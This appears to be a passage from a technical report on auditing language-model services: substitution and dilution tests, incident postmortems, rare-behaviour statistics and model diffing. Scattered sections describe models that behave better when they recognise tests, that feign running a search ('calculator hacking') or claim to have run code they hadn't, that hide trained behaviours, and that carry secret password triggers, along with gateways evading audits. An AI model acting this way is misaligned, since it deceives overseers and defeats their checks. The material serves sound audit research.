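A cleverer statistic can't remove the square if R and Q overlap everywhere. The likelihood ratio of a reply under dilution is P/Q = 1 + ε(R/Q − 1). When R/Q is bounded and ε is small, the divergence per reply is

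KL(P‖Q) ≈ (ε²/2) × E_Q[(R/Q − 1)²]

Each reply provides evidence proportional to ε², so the number of replies the auditor needs is proportional to 1/ε². The same holds for the MMD test.

In the easy case, the auditor also needs reference replies from the genuine model, which the formula for m doesn't count. If one tell triggers an alarm, the auditor must know that m genuine replies would rarely contain one, so a can't be much above 0.05/m. Finding no tells in 3,000 reference replies shows, at 95% confidence, only that a is below about 0.1%, which is enough for an audit of about 50 requests. Smaller values of ε require more requests and therefore more reference replies.

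### How well IRIS detects dilution

Zhang and colleagues created diluted services by mixing real replies from 17 models on OpenRouter. They did not find a gateway that was diluting its traffic. In a first analysis, the median number of requests needed to separate honest from diluted traffic was about 64 at a dilution share of 5%, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%, in line with the 1/ε formula. But the test they recommend for audits compares the number of tells with a measured rate for the honest model, so the number of requests it needs grows as 1/ε².

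With 80 requests, that test had an average power of 85% when the substitute answered 30% of them, 30% when it answered 10%, and 11% when it answered 5%. These averages cover 218 of the 272 possible combinations of claimed model and substitute. Zhang and colleagues left out the other 54 because the substitute produced too few additional tells. Many of those 54 involved close relatives, such as two sizes of Qwen3. The omission matters because a provider that wanted to save money unnoticed might well choose a smaller relative. Across all 272 combinations, the test had at least 95% power to detect a substitute that answered 30% of requests in only about half.

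The false-positive rate averaged 1.7% but was 55.7% for one pair, because the auditor estimates the honest rate of tells from a small sample. If that sample happens to contain none, a normal number of tells later looks suspicious. A more cautious version of the test lowered the highest false-positive rate to 39% and the average power to 78%.

The auditor can also estimate the diluted share. If a fraction f of the replies are tells, then

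ε ≈ (f − a) / (b − a)

With a = 5%, b = 65% and f = 23%, the estimate is 30%. In the experiments, the estimates were typically off by about four percentage points. Measuring b requires replies from the actual substitute. Without those replies, setting b to 100% gives a lower bound, which averaged 20% when the true share was 30%.

Planning the number of requests worked less well for dilution than for full replacement. In a separate check, Zhang and colleagues aimed for 90% power and used an average of 112 requests. Power averaged 73%, and only 18% of the combinations reached 90%. They had calibrated each combination on about 33 replies, too few to measure a and b accurately.

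A dishonest gateway might also detect requests for random strings and send only those to the genuine model. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple filter that caught three of four reworded requests. When they asked for the random bits inside a line of a device log, the replies got past a filter that checked the output, and eight replies were still enough to identify the model. They concede that a gateway that can infer a request's purpose could still evade the audit.

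### Anthropic's faults of 2025

Dilution can also happen by accident. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers, according to the company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

The first fault began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic on August 29 increased the misrouting, which peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted in Anthropic's programming tool. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so audits of the same model bought from different companies would have reached different conclusions.

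The other two faults began in late August. One sometimes gave high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The other came from a compiler error that could exclude the most likely token. This fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to two other models.

Anthropic fixed the routing fault on September 4, 30 days after it began, and finished installing the fix on all platforms on September 18. In its public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the faults.

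McAllister gives several reasons why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults. The evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another, and nobody connected the rise in complaints on August 29 with the change made that day. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where something had gone wrong. Anthropic had not been running evaluations continuously on its production systems, and it promised to start.

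The first fault was hard to see in benchmark scores. Suppose that misrouted requests were answered correctly 60% of the time instead of 80%. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 percentage points, and detecting that drop with 80% power would take about a million answers from before the fault and a million from after. If 16% were misrouted, the drop would be 3.2 points, and about 2,500 answers from each period would be enough. If every misrouted answer had contained an unmistakable sign of the fault, a sample of 375 requests would have included one with 95% probability, even at the 0.8% share. This favors checks for specific oddities, such as the tests for unexpected characters that Anthropic added.

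Some faults can be detected without statistics. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software developer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which compare a piece of code's output with a known right answer. Only the provider can run these tests on its servers' code.

The misrouting was also "sticky". After a request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages probably went there too. This breaks the assumption that requests are independent draws. Zhang and colleagues simulated the problem for a service that diluted 30% of its traffic. With independent routing, 80 requests were always enough to detect the dilution. When requests went to the same model in runs averaging 16, power fell to 77%, and nominal 95% confidence intervals for the diluted share contained the true value only 35% of the time. An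 auditor should therefore spread requests over many separate conversations and times of day.

### Changes in the product around a model

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse. This time, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes outside the model, which affected Claude Code and two related products. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to shorten waiting times. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. It had reversed or fixed all three changes by April 20.

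None of these changes affected Anthropic's API, the interface that auditors usually test. An audit through the API could have correctly found no change while programmers using Claude Code were getting worse results. Even an audit of Claude Code would have missed the March 26 bug unless the auditor left a session idle for an hour and then resumed it. Anthropic's own tests had not triggered the bug, and the company took more than a week to find its cause.

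The company began investigating complaints in early March, but at first could not distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. Neither its employees' use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. Several weeks of testing had also found nothing wrong with the word limit. After the complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and in one of them the limit lowered scores by 3%.

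### When a change looks like a loss of ability

An auditor can also find a real difference and misjudge what users have lost. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On a test that asked whether a number was prime, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

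Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all the numbers in the test were prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version still nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on a list of primes, 0% on composites and 50% on an even mixture, though it cannot tell them apart. The test had detected a large change in behavior, but because it used only primes, the change looked like a collapse in mathematical skill.

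When Chen and colleagues later used equal numbers of primes and composites, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. A constant answer would score only 50% on this test, well below 84%, so Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation doesn't account for the whole drop. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the June version's weaker response to instructions to reason step by step, so the result partly reflects a change in how the model responded to one way of prompting.

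The study's programming test had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as code without editing fell from 52% to 10%. But the June version often put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted such answers as failures without checking whether the code inside was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such changes can still hurt users, for example by breaking software that expects bare code. To measure harm, an auditor has to score the result that a particular user needs, which a test of whether two distributions are equal can't do.

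### Monitoring a service over time

Most audits describe a service on one day. Chauvin and colleagues monitored services continuously with B3IT, a method that tracks responses to prompts whose most likely tokens are nearly tied. They searched for such prompts on 131 low-cost endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. The method could not work on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because the service hid the first token.

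Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list of 93. They sent each prompt three times a day for 23 days, and eight endpoints showed a lasting change. Together's public records confirm that one of these changes occurred on January 29, 2026, when the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. Two more changes affected DeepSeek V3 on other services, at about the time Together replaced the same model. For the remaining five, nobody outside the companies knows whether the weights, the software or the hardware changed.

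Repeated checks produce more false alarms. Checking 53 endpoints daily for 23 days takes 1,219 checks, and at a false-positive rate of 5%, about 61 of them would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only if the average distance from the stored answers stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. If false alarms were independent from day to day, four in a row would occur by chance about six times in a million at a 5% rate. Requiring low distances first also prevents the rule from counting a change when the stored answers are unrepresentative, because the distance would then be high from the start.

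However, this rule misses faults that are brief or affect only some requests. The corrupted characters affected Claude Opus 4.1 only from August 25 to 28, 2025, so a four-day rule might never have reported them. Partial faults are even harder to detect with this method. Suppose a prompt normally gives two tokens with equal probability, and 16% of requests go to a server that always gives the first. The probabilities become 58% and 42%, a total variation distance of only 0.08, which is too small to detect with three answers a day.

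Cost limits how closely auditors can monitor commercial model services. Checking the 53 endpoints every hour with B3IT would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. Chauvin and colleagues contrast this with DailyBench, which tracked five services with a standard benchmark and stopped after 40 days because of the expense.

The betting test of Richter and colleagues also keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. Zhang and colleagues prefer to fix the number of requests in advance so that the client knows the price, but they suggest using their estimate as the maximum length of a betting test.

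A betting test needs a fresh answer from the reference model for every comparison. An auditor who has the model's weights can generate these answers as needed. For a closed model, the auditor has to collect them while the original version is still available. One comparison an hour for a year would use 8,760 answers.

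## Calculations and experiments on rare behaviours

An update can leave a model's average output almost unchanged and still make the model dangerous. Suppose it changes the answers to one prompt in a million. Total variation distance (TV) over the prompt distribution is the average of the TV on each prompt. The TV on a single prompt is at most 1, so the average is at most one in a million, whether the new answers contain a spelling mistake or working instructions for a weapon. A service that handles 100 million prompts would give about 100 of the changed answers.

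KL divergence has a similar problem. If P always gives a certain answer to the rare prompt and Q gives it with probability e^−50, the KL on that prompt is 50 nats, but the average over all prompts is 0.00005 nats. KL grows as an answer becomes less likely under Q, regardless of how much harm the answer does.

TV limits how much the average harm can rise, but the limit depends on the most harm a single answer can do. If one answer can do up to $10 million of harm, a TV of one in a million means the average can rise by up to $10 per prompt, or $1 billion over 100 million prompts.

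But a large divergence can be harmless. Suppose a reference model starts one in 1,000 replies with "Certainly", and fine-tuning makes it start every reply that way without changing how it continues after that word. TV is then 0.999 and KL is 6.9 nats per reply, although the fine-tuned model is no more dangerous than the reference model. An auditor who worries about a particular behavior therefore has to count how often it occurs.

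### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a behavior occurs with probability p in each trial, where a trial is one prompt from the prompt distribution and one answer. The probability that n independent trials contain no occurrence is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

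With 10,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.03%, or 30,000 occurrences in 100 million prompts. The auditor would need 300 million clean trials to lower the limit to one occurrence in 100 million prompts.

The true rate may be lower than the 3/n limit, or even zero, so the limit is not an estimate of the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that using 3/n to classify unseen side effects can make them look more common than they are.

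The rule also requires a new prompt for each trial. An auditor who collects 100 answers to each of 100 prompts has 10,000 answers, but if the behavior needs a trigger that 1% of prompts contain, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 prompts contains it. With only 100 prompts, the upper limit on the share of prompts with such a trigger is about 3%, not 0.03%. Imperfect grading also raises the limit, which doubles to 6/n if the grader recognizes only half of the occurrences.

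### Comparing two rates

An auditor often wants to know whether an update has made a behavior more common. If the rates are p₁ and p₂ and the auditor runs n trials on each model, the difference between the observed rates has variance [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true difference must be 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 + 0.84), which requires

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

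Distinguishing a rate of 1% from a rate of 1.5% takes about 7,700 trials per model. For smaller rates, detecting the same 50% relative increase takes about 78/p₁ trials per model, where p₁ is the lower rate.

| Original rate | Clean trials that rule it out at 95% confidence | Trials per model to detect a 50% increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 78,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 780,000 |
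| One in a million | 3 million | 78 million |

### Rates on real traffic

Real rates of misbehavior can be near the bottom of this table. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured them for OpenAI's GPT-5 models. They took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the new model's release, they graded real traffic the same way to check their forecasts.

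Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, hateful content rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 replies, and disallowed content about self-harm fell from 5.0 to 3.7. By the formula above, detecting the first change with 80% power takes about 99,000 replies per model, and detecting the second takes about 4 million.

Across three updates, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation forecast the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that had caused misbehavior before, was right in seven. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts of the rates were no better overall than assuming no change. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real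 rate was 35.2. Differences between the simulated and real environments were the main cause of this error.

Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehavior and found none. By the rule of three, this would rule out any single kind with a rate above 0.0004%. They set a higher limit of 0.00286% because they assumed that their search was certain to notice a kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new kinds. At that rate, a kind of misbehavior would appear about 20 times on average and fewer than ten times with probability 0.5%. Most outside auditors could not establish even this limit. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure in one of every 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

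### Sampling where the behavior is common

If a behavior's probability is far below 1/n, it usually won't occur in n trials, so an auditor has to rely on an assumption to estimate that probability. One option is the importance sampling described earlier, which draws samples from a distribution that makes the behavior common and weights each occurrence by its true probability divided by its probability under that distribution.

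Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several estimators on small transformers with one, two and four layers. Each estimator had to estimate the probability that a given token would be the model's top choice for the next token. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently from known distributions, such as the tokens of Python code. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 (4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution to find the true probabilities, then chose tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. They gave each estimator only 2^16 (65,536) runs, in which plain sampling would usually not produce the chosen token even once.

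The importance samplers used gradients to search for inputs that raise the target token's score, so they relied on the search finding the inputs that produce the token. Another method could make an estimate even if the token never occurred in the sample. It split each of the model's final internal activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part to make 2^32 artificial activations out of 2^16 real ones. The estimate was the share of these that would produce the target token. This method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

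Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But Wu and Hilton point out that a search for inputs can fail even when the probability is easy to estimate. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to this problem and found that importance sampling often estimated zero probability for the rarest tokens, while the method based on the independence assumption tended to overestimate. Their method approaches the event through a series of less extreme levels, and assumes that a distribution fitted to the model's activations remains accurate far beyond the observed data. On the one- and four-layer models, it was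 more accurate than the independence method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the independence method could do better because it mostly overestimated.

The same idea works for rare answers from larger models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Under greedy decoding, the model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers sampled per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

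To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version does so half the time. The harmful answers then have an average weight of 0.0002 and make up half of the samples, so the estimate is 0.0001. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of this size with 500 samples. They assume that the unsafe version readily produces the same harmful answers as the original. If the original gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample will not show the error.

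The method requires the model's weights and estimates the probability for one request at a time. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in a request's wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an auditor can't assume that an estimate for one wording holds for others.

### Extrapolating to more prompts

Some prompts are much more likely than others to draw out a behavior, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small set of requests to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. For each request they measured the probability p that it would produce the behavior, and converted it to a score:

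ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of each score's rarity, and extended the line to larger numbers of requests. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests therefore multiplies −ln p by the same factor. For example, if the line gives a probability of 10^−6 for the most dangerous request in 100 and 10^−5 for the most dangerous in 1,000, the factor is 5/6 and the forecast for the most dangerous in 100,000 is about 0.0003.

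In their main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that each of four Claude models would give a particular harmful answer. Using 900 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all the numbers of requests they tried, the forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases and too low in 34%.

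The sample lacks the most dangerous requests in the larger set. Jones and colleagues assume that the pattern in the top ten extends to them and that requests after release come from the same distribution. Both assumptions are plausible for many variations on one kind of question, but the first fails if the model has a hidden trigger. If one request in a million contains a secret password that switches off a model's safeguards, the top ten of 1,000 ordinary requests will contain no evidence of it.

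### RARETRAP

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduced RARETRAP, which estimates how often a model's answer exceeds some level of severity, such as a length of 20,000 tokens. An auditor can use it with access only to text. The method needs a precisely defined prompt distribution, so it generates each prompt by drawing 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and using the token embeddings of a small "surrogate" model to turn them into a string of 40 tokens. This conversion ignores grammar, so the prompts needn't resemble anything a user would write.

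The auditor sends 1,000 of these prompts to the model and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. RARETRAP creates 900 new prompts by making small random changes to the numbers behind those 100, and rejects any change that makes the answer shorter than the shortest one kept. The auditor then keeps the 100 prompts with the longest answers from the resulting 1,000 and repeats the process. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1.

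For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the first three cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last set of 1,000 answers, 33.5% reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of reaching that length was 0.1³ × 0.335, or 0.000335. This estimate took 3,700 requests. Plain sampling with as many requests would have produced about one such answer. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3% and took 1,900 requests.

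Eshra and colleagues compared the method with plain sampling in four cases, running the method five times in each. In each case, the average of the five estimates was inside plain sampling's 95% confidence interval. They do not claim the same accuracy for probabilities much lower than these.

RARETRAP relies on severity rising gradually, so that prompts with fairly long answers can lead to prompts with extremely long ones. This assumption makes sense for length and repetition, the two behaviours that Eshra and colleagues tested. It fails for a password that has no effect until every character is right, because all the other prompts look equally safe and the method can't tell which are closer to the password.

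### Prompts the auditor constructed

A rate of misbehavior depends on both the model and the prompt distribution. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 reached 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of RARETRAP's prompts when these were defined using its own embeddings, but on 0.93% when Qwen3-0.6B was the surrogate. Eshra and colleagues call such figures "controlled reference measures" and say the figures do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

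Comparing two models on the same constructed prompts is fair only for those prompts. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B fell into extreme repetition about equally often (5.7% and 5.0%). With a different surrogate, Nemotron's rate was seven times as high as Qwen3.8-27B's.

Tests on constructed or selected prompts can also show a change in the wrong direction. On OpenAI's older test, disallowed answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% for GPT-5.2 to 2.9% for GPT-5.4, but in real traffic they fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies.

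An auditor who knows how common each kind of prompt is in real use can convert audited rates into real ones. If 2% of requests of some kind produce a harmful answer, and one real prompt in 10,000 is of that kind, those requests add two harmful answers per million prompts. More generally, if no prompt is more than w times as common in real use as in the audit, the real rate is at most w times the audited rate. No such w exists if the audit leaves out any prompt that people use.

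Outside auditors usually lack recent private traffic, but public conversations can partly replace it. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The estimated rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or a test. It labeled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of standard tests as tests, and 5.4% of the real ones. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, tests will underestimate how often it misbehaves, even after correcting for how common the prompts are.

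### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

An auditor who has the model's weights and suspects a particular behavior may be able to expose it without finding the prompts that trigger it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on open examples of a suspected behavior while updating only a small random share of the parameters. They expected that a model that already had the behavior in some hidden context would need less training than other models to start showing it everywhere.

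Kane and colleagues first gave five copies of Qwen3-8B one bad behavior each, such as ignoring an obvious danger in the user's plans. The behavior appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. They trained five control models to behave well under the same system prompts. Ten attacks meant to make a model reveal its hidden behavior did not distinguish the altered models from the controls. But when they trained all ten models on examples of the bad behaviors, updating 5% of the parameters, each altered model showed its behavior more strongly than its control.

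In the same paper, Kane and colleagues ran a harder test on AuditBench, a suite of models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviors and not to confess them. They screened 13 of these models and kept the seven that met two criteria. The model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap between its rate and that of Qwen3-14B, the model it came from, had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points.

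Kane and colleagues trained each of the seven models and Qwen3-14B on 200 examples of a related behavior that both rarely showed beforehand. For a model with a hidden dislike of AI regulation, the examples dismissed companies' internal safety checks and called for rapid release. They varied the share of trainable parameters in a LoRA add-on from 0.5% to 100% and repeated the training with five random seeds. All seven models learned the related behavior more readily than Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the parameters were trainable. The models learned nothing when too few parameters were trainable, and the difference disappeared when all of them were.

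The 95% confidence intervals come from resampling the seeds and the test prompts. They show how much the results might vary with another training run or other prompts of the same kind, but not how well the method would work on other hidden behaviors. Each interval applies to a single point on a curve, and with so many intervals, some may miss the true value by chance.

Qwen3-14B is a weaker control than those in the first experiment because it had none of the extra training that the AuditBench models received, so some of the gap might come from that training in general rather than from the hidden behavior. Comparing behaviors within one model avoids this problem. An earlier search by other researchers had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. After training with 5% of the parameters,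 the model's score for false claims about running code was 64% of its score after full training, compared with zero for the other two behaviors.

Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method misses a hidden behavior or reports one that isn't there. Success on all seven models doesn't establish a low miss rate, because a method that missed 35% of such models would still succeed on all seven about 5% of the time. The screening had also already removed the models whose behavior was hardest to see. The method requires examples of the suspected behavior, and a positive result doesn't show what triggers the behavior or how often that happens in real use.

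## Experiments that look for what changed

An auditor who measures a total variation distance (TV) of 0.3 between two models still doesn't know whether the updated one is ruder, more willing to help with crimes, or just more likely to use tables. Researchers call the search for what changed model diffing, and it doesn't require the auditor to guess the change beforehand. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that it might have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o before the public saw it. But a search through thousands of possible differences also turns up some that arose by chance.

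### Reading paired answers

An auditor who has only the two models' answers can look for a description that distinguishes them. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) framed this as an optimization problem of finding the phrase, such as "is longer in sentence length", that most accurately predicts which of two texts came from which collection. In that paper, crowdworkers judged whether a phrase fitted one text better than another. Language models now do most of the work of proposing phrases and judging how well they fit.

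*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two such methods. Both start with the two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat. In the simpler method, a language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. Software then clusters similar differences, and the language model sums up each cluster in one hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers". The hypothesis is assigned to the model that most of the cluster's differences point to.

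The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activations as a short list of active "features" from a long dictionary. Many features correspond to a recognizable topic or kind of wording. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes all the answers, and the autoencoder shows which features each answer activates. A language model then describes the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers, and these descriptions become the hypotheses. Both methods need only text from the models under audit.

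Kempf and colleagues then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. They gave a judge model both answers to each prompt, without indicating which hypothesis belonged to which model, and it chose the answer that fitted the hypothesis better, or neither. They measured how well each hypothesis generalized by its frequency, the share of prompts on which the judge chose an answer, and its accuracy, the share of those choices that matched the prediction. Three other language models rated how interesting each hypothesis would be if true, and how abstract it was, from 1 (a particular token) to 5 (a general way of behaving).

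| Models compared | Differences found by reading answers | Differences found with the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice, much shorter answers, invented facts | Harmful advice, promotion of aggressive growth |
| Gemma 2 9B, before and after training to assume the user is a woman | Shorter answers, repetition, invented facts | Shorter answers, repetition |
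| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | More tables and headings | More tables, headings and mathematical notation |

The two methods' hypotheses were similar in accuracy, frequency and interestingness. They differed mainly in abstraction, which averaged 3.8 to 4.3 for the simple method and 2.4 to 3.5 for the autoencoder. For the Gemini models, one method produced the hypothesis that the newer version "uses tables", and the other produced the hypothesis that it uses more pipe and hyphen characters. Direct counts confirmed that tables became more common, rising from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%. Neither set of hypotheses was very interesting, averaging between 1.8 and 2.7 out of 5.

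The Gemma fine-tuning was meant solely to make the model assume that the user is a woman, and both methods missed this assumption. The fine-tuned model showed it when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave it much opportunity to do so. Kempf and colleagues drew 200 more answers to each of those 57 prompts from both models. The answers assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between the models. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result, so no method that works only from the answers could have found the change in them.

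### Telling discoveries from coincidences

If an auditor tests 200 proposed differences at the 5% level and none is real, about ten will pass. Testing a proposal on the same answers that suggested it is even less reliable. Suppose 1,000 properties of text have nothing to do with the update, and each is equally likely to be stronger in either model's answer. In a sample of 20 pairs of answers, about 41 of these properties will be stronger in the same model's answer at least 15 times. A language model that reads the 20 pairs and reports the clearest patterns will report some of these chance differences.

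The simple method of Kempf and colleagues is vulnerable to this problem at the clustering step, where it keeps a cluster if at least 65% of its differences point to one model. If a cluster has ten differences and each points to either model at random, the cluster passes about a third of the time. The auditor therefore has to discover differences on one set of prompts and confirm them on another.

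Fresh prompts alone don't solve the problem of many tests. The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. At the 5% level, each of 200 hypotheses then needs a p-value below 0.00025. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, but it misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. For 50 hypotheses at the 5% level, the auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.001, the second smallest with 0.002, and so on up to 0.05. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its limit, and accepts that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. On average, at most 5% of the accepted hypotheses are false.

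Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues use both safeguards in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026). They sort prompts into groups by topic and split each group into two parts. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from one part and proposes one hypothesis. A second language model then scores single answers to the prompts in the other part by how well they fit the hypothesis, without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers use a rank test to check whether the scores separate the models, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for the number of groups.

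A test of whether the method recovers known changes compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, instructed to adopt one of 36 personas, with the same model without the instruction. In four runs per persona, at least one confirmed hypothesis always described the persona, even though the prompts were about other traits. On average, 65% of the prompt groups led to such a hypothesis.

The next experiments examined three real alterations: training Llama 3.1 8B on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, editing the weights of Llama 3 8B to change ten facts, and training Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter. The table shows the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs.

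| Prompts | Hypotheses tested | Reasoning training | Ten edited facts | Forgetting Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about character traits | 135 | 108 | 41 | 0 |
| Sentences to complete (BOLD) | 50 | 25.3 | 37.3 | 10 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 15 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 0.7 |

In the last column, about 11 of 200 hypotheses passed after correction. With the correction, if the forgetting had changed nothing on the 50 groups of BOLD prompts, the chance of even one hypothesis passing in a run would be at most 5%. Without it, chance alone would produce about 11 passes at the 5% level. The hypotheses that passed describe a model that leaves blanks or gets facts wrong when completing sentences about people.

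An edit about Tirana, the capital of Albania, had the side effect that the edited model drifted into Albanian and Soviet politics when asked about entertainers. A standard test that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on the character-trait statements had shown almost no change.

A confirmed hypothesis also says something about the size of the change. Its AUC, the probability that an answer from one model scores higher than an answer from the other, implies that

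TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC))

For reasoning training, the average AUC on character traits was 0.74, which corresponds to a TV of at least 0.28 on those prompts. For forgetting Harry Potter, the average AUC on BOLD was 0.588, which corresponds to a TV of at least 0.09. These figures ignore sampling error. The weakest hypotheses that passed had AUCs of about 0.57 to 0.62, so the procedure would probably have missed subtler changes.

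A hypothesis can pass the test even if parts of it are false, because many hypotheses combine several claims and one accurate claim may be enough to tell the models apart. Pope and colleagues also have a language model condense the confirmed hypotheses into themes, but they don't test the themes themselves. One theme was that the model with edited facts more often justified harm or deception. An auditor should treat that as a lead and test it separately.

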